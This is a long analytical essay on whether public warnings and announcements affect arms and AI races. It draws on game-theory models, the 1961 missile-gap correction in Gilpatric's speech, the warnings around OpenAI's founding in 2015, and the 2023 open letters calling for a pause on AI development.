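In the 2026 models, new evidence of danger usually favours restraint because it lowers the value of racing. Fudenberg and Koh note an exception. If the danger comes from AI models that already exist and continues after development stops, higher background risk can prolong the race, since firms have less of a future to protect. A warning that catastrophe is likely whatever anyone does might have this effect, but a warning that the next step is much more dangerous than the last would not. Separate models cover whether a developer would choose to publish such a warning.

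These results are little help in judging the effect of a public statement that reveals no new facts. In all these models the players already know that they are racing and what the rules are, and each knows that the others know. In part of *Racing to Ruin* they are unsure whether a rival would ever stop, but an announcement that a race is on would not resolve that uncertainty. Announcing the race therefore changes nothing in the models, but only because the modellers assumed common knowledge of it at the start. The models are not evidence for the redundancy argument, which requires real companies and governments to have that common knowledge.

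A public statement that contains no new facts might still help the firms stop together when their trust in each other is at an intermediate level. At that level, stopping together and racing to disaster are both equilibria in *Racing to Ruin*, and the model does not determine which one occurs. To stop together, the firms need a date that each expects the other to observe. A public call to stop on a particular day could supply that date without revealing anything about capabilities. Fudenberg and Koh do not model such a call, and its success would depend on whether each firm believed that the other was taking it seriously.

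The models leave out voters, legislators and investors. They also fix the number of competitors before the race begins, so a public statement cannot persuade anyone to join. Evidence of how publicity affects people outside the race has to come from the historical record.

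## The missile gap and the Gilpatric speech, 1957-1961

Between 1957 and 1961, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was ahead of the United States in long-range nuclear missiles, or soon would be, a supposed lead known as the missile gap. The Soviet Union never had more of these missiles in service than the United States during those years, as Greg Thielmann writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, knew how few he had. President Dwight Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed, and his successor, John F. Kennedy, had strong evidence by September 1961 that it did not. A month later, Kennedy's government said so publicly. Because different people learned the facts at different times, the case gives some idea of what publicity adds when rivals are already well informed.

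### Sputnik and the missiles nobody could find

In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. On 4 October it launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Eisenhower's officials had some warning. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a study for the CIA by Bird and Bird, reports that a U-2 spy plane had photographed the missile test site on 5 August. The Soviet Union had also announced its satellite plans, but the launch still shocked most Americans.

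In November a committee appointed by Eisenhower finished a secret study, the Gaither Report, and its alarming conclusions soon reached the newspapers. The fear behind it, as the journalist Fred Kaplan described it at the JFK Library's 2011 panel *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, was that by 1961 the Soviet Union might have several hundred ICBMs and the United States only a few dozen. A surprise attack could then destroy most American bombers on the ground, leaving too few to strike back.

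Congress and the administration responded quickly. In 1958 Congress created NASA to run the civilian space programme and passed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and teaching in science, mathematics and languages. The Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, now called DARPA. Bird and Bird write that the government also began or sped up about a dozen strategic attack programmes at the same time.

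Some of this would have happened anyway, since the United States was already developing ICBMs and a satellite before Sputnik. The student loans and the large number of weapons programmes seem less likely without public alarm. But Sputnik was a real achievement, so the alarm would have been considerable even if everyone had known how few missiles the Soviet Union had.

Eisenhower knew less about Soviet missiles than we might now assume. The U-2 flights covered the test sites well but missed most of the places where the Soviet Union might have deployed missiles. Eisenhower also stopped the flights for 16 months at the height of the controversy, partly because he hoped for an arms control agreement. When analysts found no missiles in the photographs, they could not tell whether there were none or the flights had missed them. Proof came only with Corona, the first spy satellite. Its first fully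 successful mission, in August 1960, brought back more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights together.

Eisenhower could not explain why he doubted the missile gap without revealing the U-2. Kaplan told the panel that nobody in Congress knew about the plane. According to the historian Timothy Naftali, the Air Force was leaking its own estimates, which rested on the most extreme assumptions about Soviet missiles. So journalists and senators heard the most frightening numbers, and heard the president deny them without explaining why.

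In early 1960, the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, refused to tell senators what the latest estimate contained. Senator Stuart Symington then asked him to divide 36, the forecast number of Soviet ICBMs, by 12, the number of American ones. According to the historian John Prados, the New York Times reported the next day that Dulles had conceded a three-to-one Soviet lead. The Soviet Union had put its first ICBM on combat duty that January.

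Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. He boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, and he told his son that the real number mattered less than whether Americans believed in Soviet power. His first ICBM was too cumbersome to deploy widely, so in late 1959 he chose to cut conventional forces and put money into better missiles, which would take years. In the meantime, his boasts hid how few missiles he had. Khrushchev may have known how well the boasts were working, since Prados says Moscow had recruited an American army colonel, William Whalen, who could read the secret national estimates. Naftali thinks Khrushchev did not understand that his bluff gave the United States a reason to build more missiles and so increase its lead.

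### The numbers in 1961

American estimates fell as the photographs came in. The table combines figures from the Arms Control Association, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the joint estimate of September 1961, which the State Department published as *National Intelligence Estimate*. The first two rows give the CIA's view, and the last two give the intelligence agencies' joint view, from which the Air Force dissented.

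| When analysts made the estimate | Date it refers to | Soviet ICBMs, main estimate | Air Force estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1957 | 1960 | 100 | 500 |
| 1960 | Mid-1961 | 150 | 200 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1961 (Air Force) or September 1961 | 10–25 | About 50 |
| September 1961 | Mid-1963 | 75–125 | About 250 |

The Army and Navy had forecast that the Soviets would have only 50 ICBMs in mid-1961, but few people took them seriously because both services competed with the Air Force for money. As late as June 1961, the joint estimate was still between 50 and 100, according to Gresham. Kaplan and Prados both put the true number in 1961 at four.

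The Soviet Union was weak only at long range. The September estimate also put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at 250 to 300, most of them within reach of western Europe. Those missiles could not hit the United States from Soviet territory.

### What Gilpatric made public

News that there was no missile gap was already leaking by October 1961. In February the new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters so informally. This embarrassed the White House, because Kennedy had campaigned on the gap, and the story dropped out of the news within days. At the end of September Joseph Alsop, the columnist who had done most to promote the missile gap, reported that estimates of Soviet missile numbers had fallen sharply.

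Kennedy's advisers then had to decide whether to tell Khrushchev officially what they knew. He was threatening to sign a treaty with East Germany that would end Western rights of access to Berlin, and his supposed missiles strengthened his threats. Telling him would weaken those threats and might make him more careful. It might also frighten him into building faster, and it would show him how good American intelligence had become, as an unsigned history on Weapons and Warfare notes.

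They chose a speech by McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, to a meeting of business executives in Hot Springs, Virginia, on 21 October. Time's *Our Real Strength* printed long extracts. Gilpatric said that the United States had 600 heavy bombers and tens of thousands of vehicles for delivering nuclear weapons, including short-range ones. He said that even after a surprise attack, it could hit back with at least as much force as the Soviet Union could use by striking first. Real Time 1960s' *Kennedy spokesman* also reports him saying that the Iron Curtain was not so impenetrable that Washington had to take Kremlin boasts at face value.

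Khrushchev already knew the state of his own missile force. Roger Hilsman, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau at the time, argued in his memoir *To Move a Nation* (1967) that finding out the Americans knew it too must have frightened Moscow. Khrushchev's bluff could work only while they were unsure. He might have guessed that they knew from Alsop's column, but he could dismiss that as gossip, unlike a speech that Kennedy had read in advance and the secretary of state had edited.

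The speech also made the American position common knowledge, since everyone now knew that everyone else had heard it. Khrushchev had boasted of missiles he didn't have to impress European governments, communist parties abroad and his own colleagues, as well as Kennedy. The timing was awkward for him because a Soviet party congress was meeting in Moscow, and the Chinese delegation had just walked out after a public quarrel.

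A government's claim to be ahead is often weak evidence, because a government that was behind would also have reason to make it. Gilpatric's claim was easier to believe because Khrushchev could compare it with what he knew of his own forces. American officials also showed photographs to their NATO allies, expecting Soviet spies to hear about it.

Gilpatric also meant the speech for the allies. In a 1986 interview for the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*, he said it was meant to convince Moscow that the United States would meet any threat to Berlin, and to persuade NATO governments to build up their conventional forces so that the alliance would not have to answer every attack with nuclear weapons. He thought the speech had made his talks with the British, Italian and West German defence ministers easier. This is a modest claim from the man who gave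 the speech, but the allies probably did learn something new from it.

### What the speech did and did not cause

Nine days after the speech, the Soviet Union exploded the largest bomb in history, with a force of 50 million tons of TNT. *An unearthly spectacle* (Wellerstein 2021) shows that Khrushchev had approved the project in July and announced the test to the party congress on 17 October, four days before Gilpatric spoke, so the speech did not prompt the test. Weapons and Warfare suggests that Kennedy had goaded Khrushchev on 11 October by listing American military increases at a press conference. At most, that could have affected how Khrushchev presented a test that his scientists had been preparing for three months.

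Some of the bomb's designers later said that foreign press speculation in 1960 about even larger bombs had helped to inspire them. When the Soviet government announced in August 1961 that it could build a 100-megaton weapon, American officials publicly dismissed such bombs as pointless, while an official at the Atomic Energy Commission asked the weapons laboratories what it would take to make one. By 18 October the commission's chairman could tell Kennedy that a crash programme would need six months to a year. The announcement led to American studies, but the United States never built such a bomb.

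Bird and Bird write that the new estimate exposed Khrushchev's deception just as the Berlin crisis was coming to a head. But Khrushchev dropped his year-end deadline for the German treaty on 17 October, in the same speech in which he announced the test, so Gilpatric's later speech cannot have caused that. Naftali gives more weight to the summer, when Kennedy sent reinforcements and refused to change his position. Better intelligence may have made Kennedy firmer then, but he could act on it without publishing it.

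The clearest immediate effect of Gilpatric's speech was an angry one from the Soviet defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky. He brought his congress address forward to 23 October, mocked Gilpatric by name and boasted of warheads far bigger than the American ones.

The most serious charge against the speech is that it led to the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States discovered that Khrushchev was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Hilsman made this charge in the 1960s, and Naftali, who has worked with Soviet records, supports a version of it. Khrushchev told his colleagues that the Americans now meant to use their strength to force concessions, as he had tried to do. His whole security strategy had assumed that they would not find out how weak he was. When they did, he decided to put pressure on them around the world, and Naftali believes that Cuba was the result.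 In *The Roswell Gilpatric Speech, 1961* (2022), an online excerpt from his book *The Doomsday Machine*, Daniel Ellsberg, who helped to draft the speech, accepts some blame for "greasing the skids" towards the crisis.

Khrushchev's decision to put missiles in Cuba also has explanations that don't depend on the speech. He wanted to protect Cuba, which American-backed exiles had invaded at the Bay of Pigs in April 1961, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. Air Force Magazine (2012) treats his low opinion of Kennedy as fundamental, because he thought that a president who had fumbled the invasion would give way again. Naftali's account is nearly the opposite, with Khrushchev acting out of fear, but he could have feared American missiles and still had a low opinion of Kennedy.

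The imbalance itself also gave Khrushchev a strong motive. He had a handful of missiles that could reach the United States from home and hundreds of medium-range ones that could not. Moving some of those to Cuba would fix the problem cheaply and quickly. He would have known this even if Gilpatric had stayed silent. The speech took away an alternative, which was to rely on boasts until his new ICBMs were ready.

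Kennedy could have removed that alternative privately. He and his brother Robert had a private channel to Khrushchev, but Naftali found no sign that anyone in the administration had proposed using it for this. Khrushchev would then have learned that Washington knew, without being publicly humiliated. Naftali doesn't claim to know whether Khrushchev would have behaved differently. The speech probably made the Cuban gamble somewhat more likely, but Soviet leaders didn't approve it until seven months later, and too much else happened in that time to quantify the effect.

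The speech is even harder to blame for the later growth of the Soviet missile force. A month before Gilpatric spoke, American analysts already expected the Soviet Union to have 75 to 125 ICBM launchers by mid-1963, because a better missile was nearly ready.

### Why America kept building

American defence leaders still wanted more missiles in September 1961, the month of the revised estimate, though one might expect the truth to stop a build-up driven by false fears. The table in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Kennedy* lists their proposals for buying more Minutemen, the new American ICBM, in the next budget. The Air Force wanted 600, while the Army, the Navy and the defence secretary each recommended 100. Another 600 were already on order, according to *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to President Kennedy, November 13*.

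In November the administration settled on 1,200 ICBMs, later cut to 1,000. Weapons and Warfare puts the November figure about 50% above what Kennedy and McNamara thought justified, which implies they would have preferred roughly 800. Kaplan says that the White House had wanted 600 Minutemen and that the Air Force's bomber command had asked for 10,000. When Kennedy asked McNamara why he had chosen 1,000, McNamara said he could not get the military chiefs to accept fewer.

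Kennedy also blamed Congress, and in early 1962 he admitted that he could not rationally defend the demand for more weapons. Three years of public alarm had produced contracts, military plans and politicians committed to a large force, and these remained after the estimate of Soviet missiles fell. Announcing American superiority also created little pressure to stop building, since few voters object to being ahead. In his speech, Gilpatric had boasted of faster Polaris submarine deliveries and greater capacity to make Minuteman missiles.

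The United States also had a respectable argument for building more missiles. The photographs of 1961 had shown how many missiles the Soviet Union had, but not how many it intended to build. Missiles take years to produce, and the Soviet Union had the factories to expand quickly if it chose to. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara explained the build-up as insurance against that possibility. He conceded that with better information about Soviet plans, the United States would not have needed so large an arsenal.

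The correction still had some effect. McNamara's proposals slowed the planned growth in missile production, and he would have found it harder to resist the Air Force without the new estimate. But he could already use that secret estimate to argue his case before Gilpatric spoke publicly.

### Why rivals keep quiet about what both know

Governments often keep quiet about facts their rivals already know. The political scientist Austin Carson studies such open secrets in *Secret Wars* (2018), and one of his main cases is the Korean War. From November 1950, Soviet pilots fought American ones over North Korea in planes with Chinese or North Korean markings. American intelligence soon knew, partly from hearing the pilots speak Russian on the radio, but Washington did not expose them.

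Carson argues that both governments kept the secret because they wanted to keep the war limited. If American voters had learned that Soviet pilots were killing Americans, they might have demanded retaliation against the Soviet Union. Moscow made it easier for Washington to hold back by hiding the pilots, and also signalled that it did not want a wider war. Washington sent the same signal by keeping the secret. Both governments already knew about the pilots, so the silence was useful only because of its effect on everyone else.

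The U-2 flights were another open secret between the two governments. Soviet radar tracked them from 1956, and Moscow complained through diplomatic channels, but for nearly four years it did not tell its own public that American planes were crossing the country unharmed. In May 1960 a Soviet missile shot one down. Khrushchev publicised the shootdown, and Eisenhower publicly took responsibility for the flights. A summit in Paris collapsed two weeks later, although both leaders had already known about the flights.

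James Fearon, another political scientist, offers a reason why public positions are harder to abandon. His 1994 article, *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, analyses audience costs, the political damage leaders suffer at home if they take a public stand and then retreat. Suppose a conflict would do a leader 5 units of harm and giving way would do 2, so the leader gives way. If a public threat adds an audience cost of 4, giving way now does 6 units of harm, and the leader prefers the conflict. An opponent who understands this has good reason to concede. But if both leaders have made public threats, they may end up in a conflict that neither wanted.

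Researchers disagree about how large these costs are. In survey experiments published in 2007, Michael Tomz found that Americans disapproved more of a president who made a threat and backed down than of one who stayed out. In a 2011 study of real crises, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard found that leaders usually avoid clear threats, and that voters care more about the policy than about consistency.

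Fearon's theory fits Gilpatric's speech only loosely, because Gilpatric mostly stated facts. It fits Kennedy's conduct a year later much better. In September 1962 Kennedy publicly warned that the United States would not tolerate offensive missiles in Cuba. When they turned up, he told his advisers, "Last month I should have said we don't care." Because he had said the opposite, he thought doing nothing had become more dangerous. The settlement depended partly on secrecy, because Kennedy could agree to take the American missiles out of Turkey much more easily in private than in public. He did so on the condition that Moscow not reveal the bargain, which most of his advisers feared would wreck NATO.

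### Two limits on the comparison with AI companies

Missiles are much easier to count than AI capabilities. ICBM sites in 1961 were large and fixed, and most of the argument over the missile gap ended once satellites could photograph enough of the Soviet Union. No photograph can show how good an unreleased model is, and the scores AI companies report for their own models are not directly comparable. A developer that announced a lead over its rivals would leave more room for doubt than Gilpatric did, and a weaker rival could keep up a bluff for longer.

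The other difference is that no authority stood above the United States and the Soviet Union. Public alarm could move Congress, but Congress could act only on the American side of the race, and it mostly sped that side up. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all operate under American law, so alarmed voters could press for a rule that slowed all three at once. The missile race is a closer match for the AI contest between the United States and China.

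## Warnings about AI and the founding of OpenAI, 2014-2015

The AI race has been easier to join than the missile race, in which the United States and the Soviet Union were the only serious competitors and a speech was unlikely to add a third. In December 2015 Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, announced a new AI laboratory called OpenAI. Both had publicly warned that advanced AI might destroy humanity. If warnings like theirs helped lead to OpenAI's founding, publicity can change who is in a race as well as how the racers behave.

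### From the sale of DeepMind to the launch of OpenAI

In January 2014 Google paid about $400 million for DeepMind, a London company trying to build AI with the general abilities of a person. DeepMind made Google promise to set up an ethics board for AI. That summer the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which argued that people might be unable to control an AI much more intelligent than themselves. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter. *Superintelligence FAQ* quotes Musk calling superintelligence "our greatest existential threat", alongside warnings from Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates.

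In early 2015 Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a charity, for research on the risks of AI. This was a lot for such a small field. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two of the field's main organisations at about $1 million each.

That February, in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and recommended Bostrom's book. In a second post a few days later, he called on governments to regulate the technology.

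*OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces an email that Altman sent Musk three months later, on 25 May. Altman wrote that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a Manhattan Project to build AI, with a nonprofit holding the technology on behalf of the world. Musk replied that this was "probably worth a conversation".

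By 24 June Altman had a plan for a laboratory that would start with seven to ten people. He and Musk had also discussed a "regulation letter", apparently a public call for rules on AI. Altman wanted to hold the letter until the laboratory was under way, when he expected more people to support the letter. Musk agreed to everything, so the founders planned to enter the race before issuing another public warning.

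Altman and Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, planned to raise $100 million. In November, Musk told them to announce $1 billion instead, because he thought $100 million would sound "hopeless" beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He promised to cover whatever other donors did not give. OpenAI later said, as Fortune (2024) reported, that Musk ended up giving the nonprofit under $45 million, while other donors gave over $90 million.

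Musk wanted the announcement to win over the public, but he told Altman that its whole point was to attract talented researchers. DeepMind, OpenAI's main rival, had already heard the news. On 11 December, a few hours before the announcement, Altman learned that DeepMind was preparing large counteroffers for everyone joining OpenAI and had been cornering them at a conference. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. Potential recruits and donors learned much more from the announcement than DeepMind did.

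Many of these emails became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing it of betraying its charitable mission. The founders testified at the trial in April and May 2026, but it produced no ruling on what they had intended. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found Musk had sued too late and did not consider the merits. According to DW, the judge accepted the verdict and dismissed his claims, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

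### How warnings could have recruited a competitor

Critics of AI warnings can argue that the warnings recruited people to build AI. On this account, Bostrom and others persuaded two well-connected men that AI would be immensely powerful. The two could have concluded that nobody should build it, but they thought somebody would and didn't want it to be Google, so they set up their own laboratory.

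Some of the emails support this reading. Field's *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman* describes one from November 2015 in which Musk offered to take time away from Tesla and SpaceX. He wrote that if he really believed AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "then action should follow belief". He suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, as the opposite of DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach".

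Altman has also credited Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had been writing about the dangers of superintelligent AI since the early 2000s. In a February 2023 tweet, quoted by Smoking Robot (2023), Altman said that Yudkowsky had been "critical in the decision to start openai" and had helped DeepMind get funding. Alton, in *The end is nigh*, likewise writes that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder. If so, people worried about AI helped to create both Google's laboratory and the one that Musk and Altman set up to beat it. But the tweet reads more like a taunt than a careful history, since Yudkowsky had been publicly attacking companies like Altman's.

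Before he wrote his book, Bostrom had described a similar mechanism in *Information Hazards* (2011), which defines an attention hazard as a risk created by merely drawing attention to a potent idea or data, even if it is already known. His example is an enemy choosing among countless ways to do harm, most of which would not work well. If the defenders keep talking about viruses, the enemy can guess that viruses are more promising than explosives or chemicals. This saves the enemy a long search, even though information about all three was already in the library.

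People know far more than they can think about at once, so a reminder may change what they do. This is a direct objection to the redundancy argument's second premise, that information changes behaviour only if it is new. A reminder also works differently from common knowledge, because it can affect a single listener regardless of what that listener thinks others believe.

OpenAI is an imperfect example, because its founders wanted to prevent harm. But they too had to choose among many possible projects. A billionaire who hopes to influence the future could spend his money on rockets, medicine or politics, and a warning that AI may decide the fate of humanity gives him a reason to put AI first. Bostrom thought that clumsy attempts to suppress an idea often backfire by suggesting that it is valuable, and he did not conclude that people should keep quiet.

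A new competitor could do considerable harm. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a third team to a two-team race raises the chance of disaster from 42% to 53% with public knowledge and from 33% to 50% with private knowledge. The example assumes full enmity, which is extreme, but Musk's feelings about DeepMind were close to it. In February 2016 he wrote that the company was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be "really bad news".

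The founders expected OpenAI to be more careful than Google, which would reduce the risk OpenAI added if they were right. But by December 2016 Musk worried that DeepMind was moving too fast for OpenAI to catch up, and that making OpenAI a nonprofit had weakened its sense of urgency. OpenAI's founding also led to more competitors, since former employees started Anthropic and Musk founded xAI in 2023.

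DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, warned Musk in January 2016 that OpenAI's plan to publish its research was "actually very dangerous". He attached Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), which compared the plan to sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb. Ilya Sutskever, who led OpenAI's research, told Musk privately that it would make sense to share less as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for recruitment in the meantime. Musk agreed, and the warning did not make either of them reconsider whether to continue with OpenAI.

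### What might have happened without the warnings

Both founders would have known about DeepMind without reading about it in a book, because Musk had invested in the company before Google bought it and the sale was widely reported.

Altman's interest in building AI may also be older than his fear of it. He told Bloomberg that in 2014 people were afraid to talk to him because he was saying he wanted to start an effort to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI about as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks (repeated in Fortune, 2025). Brockman testified that when he was leaving the payments company Stripe, he told Altman he was considering "an AI thing" and Altman said he was too (Lopatto, 2026).

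Musk's evidence on this point is hard to use. He told the court that he would have created something like OpenAI on his own (Robertson, 2026). He also said that he came up with the idea and that OpenAI would not exist without him, according to The Decoder. Both claims helped his case, and the second fits poorly with the email of 25 May, in which Altman makes the proposal and Musk gives a lukewarm reply. The two may have discussed the idea earlier.

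Large companies were already competing for the researchers OpenAI wanted. In February 2016 Brockman reported that Facebook had verbally offered one member of OpenAI's team about $1.25 million a year, and that Google was paying $165,000 plus $600,000 in stock to a researcher he hoped to hire. Most of these people would have worked on AI anyway. OpenAI's early effect was largely to move them between laboratories and push up their pay.

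A new laboratory would therefore probably have appeared within a few years even if Bostrom had never published his book. The warnings may have had more influence on the kind of organisation the founders chose. They made it a nonprofit, described safety as "a first-class requirement", and planned a safety board that would act as a "second key" for releasing anything dangerous. A start-up founded only to make money would have had less reason to do any of this. It might also have found it harder to hire people who could earn more at Google.

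### Public and private warnings

The documents give some idea of which warnings were public and which were private, though not enough to measure the effect of either.

The best evidence that public warnings influenced the founders concerns their general fear of AI. Musk and Altman both recommended Bostrom's book, and Altman published his first post before he suggested the laboratory. But in their first recorded responses to that fear, Musk funded safety research and Altman asked for regulation, rather than trying to build AI.

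The proposal for a laboratory added the beliefs that AI was inevitable and that Google should not be the one to build it. Private conversations seem to have mattered more, at least for Musk. He testified that he had raised his worries about AI with Larry Page, Google's co-founder, and that Page called him a "specieist" for putting humans ahead of digital life. He told the court that OpenAI exists because of that remark (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*). He also said that Google then had all the money, computers and talent, and that nobody counterbalanced it (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

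Musk was testifying 11 years later, in a case where it helped him to have had noble motives. But the emails confirm that he and Altman were worried about Google in particular. If his story is roughly right, his private warning failed to slow the leading company and gave him a reason to compete. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), Musk testified that he also warned President Obama, but that this had little effect because AI was not yet good enough to "seem scary smart".

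Altman also had private sources. Hagey (2025), in *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, gives weight to Altman's conversations with Peter Thiel about DeepMind's progress. Yudkowsky had helped to connect Thiel, an investor, with the company. Yudkowsky's influence cannot be classed as purely public or private, because he published a great deal and also made introductions.

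Public warnings probably did less to bring about OpenAI than their critics claim. They helped convince the founders that AI mattered, but keeping the subject out of the newspapers would not have stopped Musk from talking to Page or Altman from talking to Thiel. The content of a warning may matter more than its audience. Someone who hears only that AI is dangerous can support research or regulation, but someone who also hears that it is unstoppable and that the leading company cannot be trusted has a reason to enter the race. This conclusion is based on two unusual people and might not hold for others.

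### Who is left to recruit

The laboratory that Altman proposed in June 2015 could have fit in a spare building. In 2016 OpenAI had 52 employees and about $13 million in revenue, mostly from donations, according to the tax return that Field describes. A few rich people could pay for a laboratory of that size. By December 2018 Musk thought that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately", and that even several hundred million dollars would not make it a serious rival to Google. In 2026 Brockman testified that OpenAI was spending $50 billion, according to The Nightly's *OpenAI executive Greg Brockman tells jury he feared Elon Musk*.

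Very few organisations could raise that much money, and they all know about AI by now. An attention hazard is largest when an idea is public but neglected, as this one was in 2014. Another speech about the AI race is unlikely to alert a large technology company to anything it has missed.

New companies can still start with less. Sutskever left OpenAI in 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which raised $1 billion within a few months. He had worked on AI for over a decade, so he didn't need a newspaper article to learn that it was important. People like him may still start competitors because they distrust the existing companies, but they will mostly form that opinion from working in the field.

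Warnings might have more effect on investors, who could put more money into existing developers after hearing how powerful their models are. Warnings could also draw attention to a method that rivals have neglected, which would be closer to Bostrom's original example than anything that happened in 2015. Among possible new entrants, warnings are most likely to influence governments that have not yet decided whether to compete.

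## The open letters of 2023

By the spring of 2023, the leading AI developers knew they were racing. ChatGPT had come out the previous November, Microsoft and Google had followed with their own chatbots, and OpenAI had just released a stronger model, GPT-4. Two public warnings appeared over the next ten weeks. The first described the race and called for the companies to stop for six months. The heads of three leading companies signed the second, which described the danger in one sentence and made no specific request. The companies already knew about both the race and the danger, so the redundancy argument predicts that neither warning would change what they did.

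### A request to stop at GPT-4

The Future of Life Institute, the charity to which Musk had given $10 million in 2015, released the first letter on 29 March. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) describes laboratories "locked in an out-of-control race" and asks them all to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, starting immediately. The letter requires the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include "all key actors", and it calls on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies cannot arrange a pause quickly. Developers and outside experts would use the pause to write shared safety rules for independent auditors to enforce.

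The request was narrower than a ban on AI research. Companies could keep selling their existing models and working on smaller ones, as the institute explained two days later in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI Experiments* (2023).

OpenAI had written that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and for the most advanced developers to agree to limit the growth of computing power. In the letter, the institute replied, "That point is now." The letter gave OpenAI no new information about the risks, but it proposed a time to stop, which two firms that half trust each other lack in *Racing to Ruin*.

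*Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023) also lists the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and the heads of two smaller developers, Stability AI and Conjecture, as early signatories. More than 26,000 people had signed by mid-April, including researchers at DeepMind, according to The Next Web. The total is now 31,810. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign.

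### What the developers did

No leading company announced a pause. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google did not immediately comment, and a spokesman for Anthropic told Kahn that it was helpful for people to debate different approaches to safety.

At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on 13 April, Sam Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", but he also disclosed that OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). A month later he told a Senate subcommittee that OpenAI had no plans to start training GPT-5 in the next six months, and that it had waited more than six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*).

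Nobody outside OpenAI could check whether it kept to those plans. If it did, it came close to doing what the letter asked, since the six months would have ended in late September. But Altman did not present this as a response to the letter. He told the senators that he saw no reason not to train a new model, so the gap probably reflected OpenAI's own schedule.

Altman's remarks may have been more useful to competitors than to the campaign for a pause. The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) concluded that Google, which was developing a model called Gemini, should have the most powerful AI by the end of the year. Google released Gemini that December. It had started the project before Altman spoke, so his remarks didn't prompt it, but they can't have given Google any reason to wait.

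Musk, the letter's most famous signatory, was starting a competitor. OpenAI, his opponent in court, says he began his company xAI in March 2023, the month of the letter. He signed shortly before xAI was incorporated, according to notes on the 2026 trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle over OpenAI*. When OpenAI's lawyer asked why he had not disclosed his plans, Musk replied that it was "just an open, non-binding letter". He said he founded xAI because a pause did not "seem realistic", so he might as well be the one to win, according to *Hey Grok, Is Elon Giving Up on A.I.?* (2026). The company unveiled its chatbot, Grok, on 4 November 2023, according to *xAI (company)*.

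The letter is unlikely to have caused any of this, because Musk had distrusted both Google and OpenAI for years. Founding xAI does not prove that he signed in bad faith, since in a trust dilemma he could have wanted everyone to stop and still raced. But OpenAI could not tell whether he was sincere, and the letter's terms made this worse. A limit set at GPT-4 restrained only companies that had already reached it, so a newcomer could have spent the six months catching up without breaking the pause.

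### Why nobody paused

The letter called for a verifiable pause but, as Kahn noted at the time, did not explain how anyone would verify one. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether its chips are training a new model or running an old one. The letter also did not define "powerful". Andrew Ng, a prominent computer scientist who called the proposal "a terrible idea", argued that only governments could enforce it. Senator Cory Booker said at the May hearing that "Nobody's pausing" and that no institution existed that could force a pause.

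No company offered to stop first, and none publicly promised to stop if the others did. A company would have risked very little by making a conditional promise, since it would have been bound only once its rivals had joined. Those rivals would also have learned more from the promise than from thousands of signatures by people who did not run frontier developers. The letter's organisers collected names from individuals and had no such promises to show the companies.

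People also disagreed about what the six months were for. Altman objected to a pause of fixed length, asking "Do we pause for another six?" He wanted audits and safety standards that a model would have to pass before training. IBM's witness at the same hearing, Christina Montgomery, preferred to spend the time on ethics and safety rules without stopping development. Gary Marcus, a scientist who had signed the letter, told the senators that he took it "spiritually, not literally". He thought the moratorium should cover releases to very large numbers of people, but that research should continue.

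Emily Bender, a linguist whose work the letter cites, thought the signatories were worried about the wrong dangers. She wrote on Twitter that the real harms came from concentrated power and damage to the information people rely on, and had never come from AI being too powerful.

For OpenAI, the deeper obstacle may have been that its leaders did not think the next model was dangerous enough to justify a pause. Altman told the senators that he expected OpenAI to find things it did not understand and need to "take a pause", but that it had not seen such a thing yet. Amodei took a similar view in 2026, writing that a pause would have made little sense in 2023. If both men meant this, even inspectors in every data centre would not have produced a pause, because neither believed that stopping together was worth much. Foreign competition gave politicians a separate reason to refuse. Senator Richard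 Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, said "The world won't wait" and mentioned adversaries who were moving ahead.

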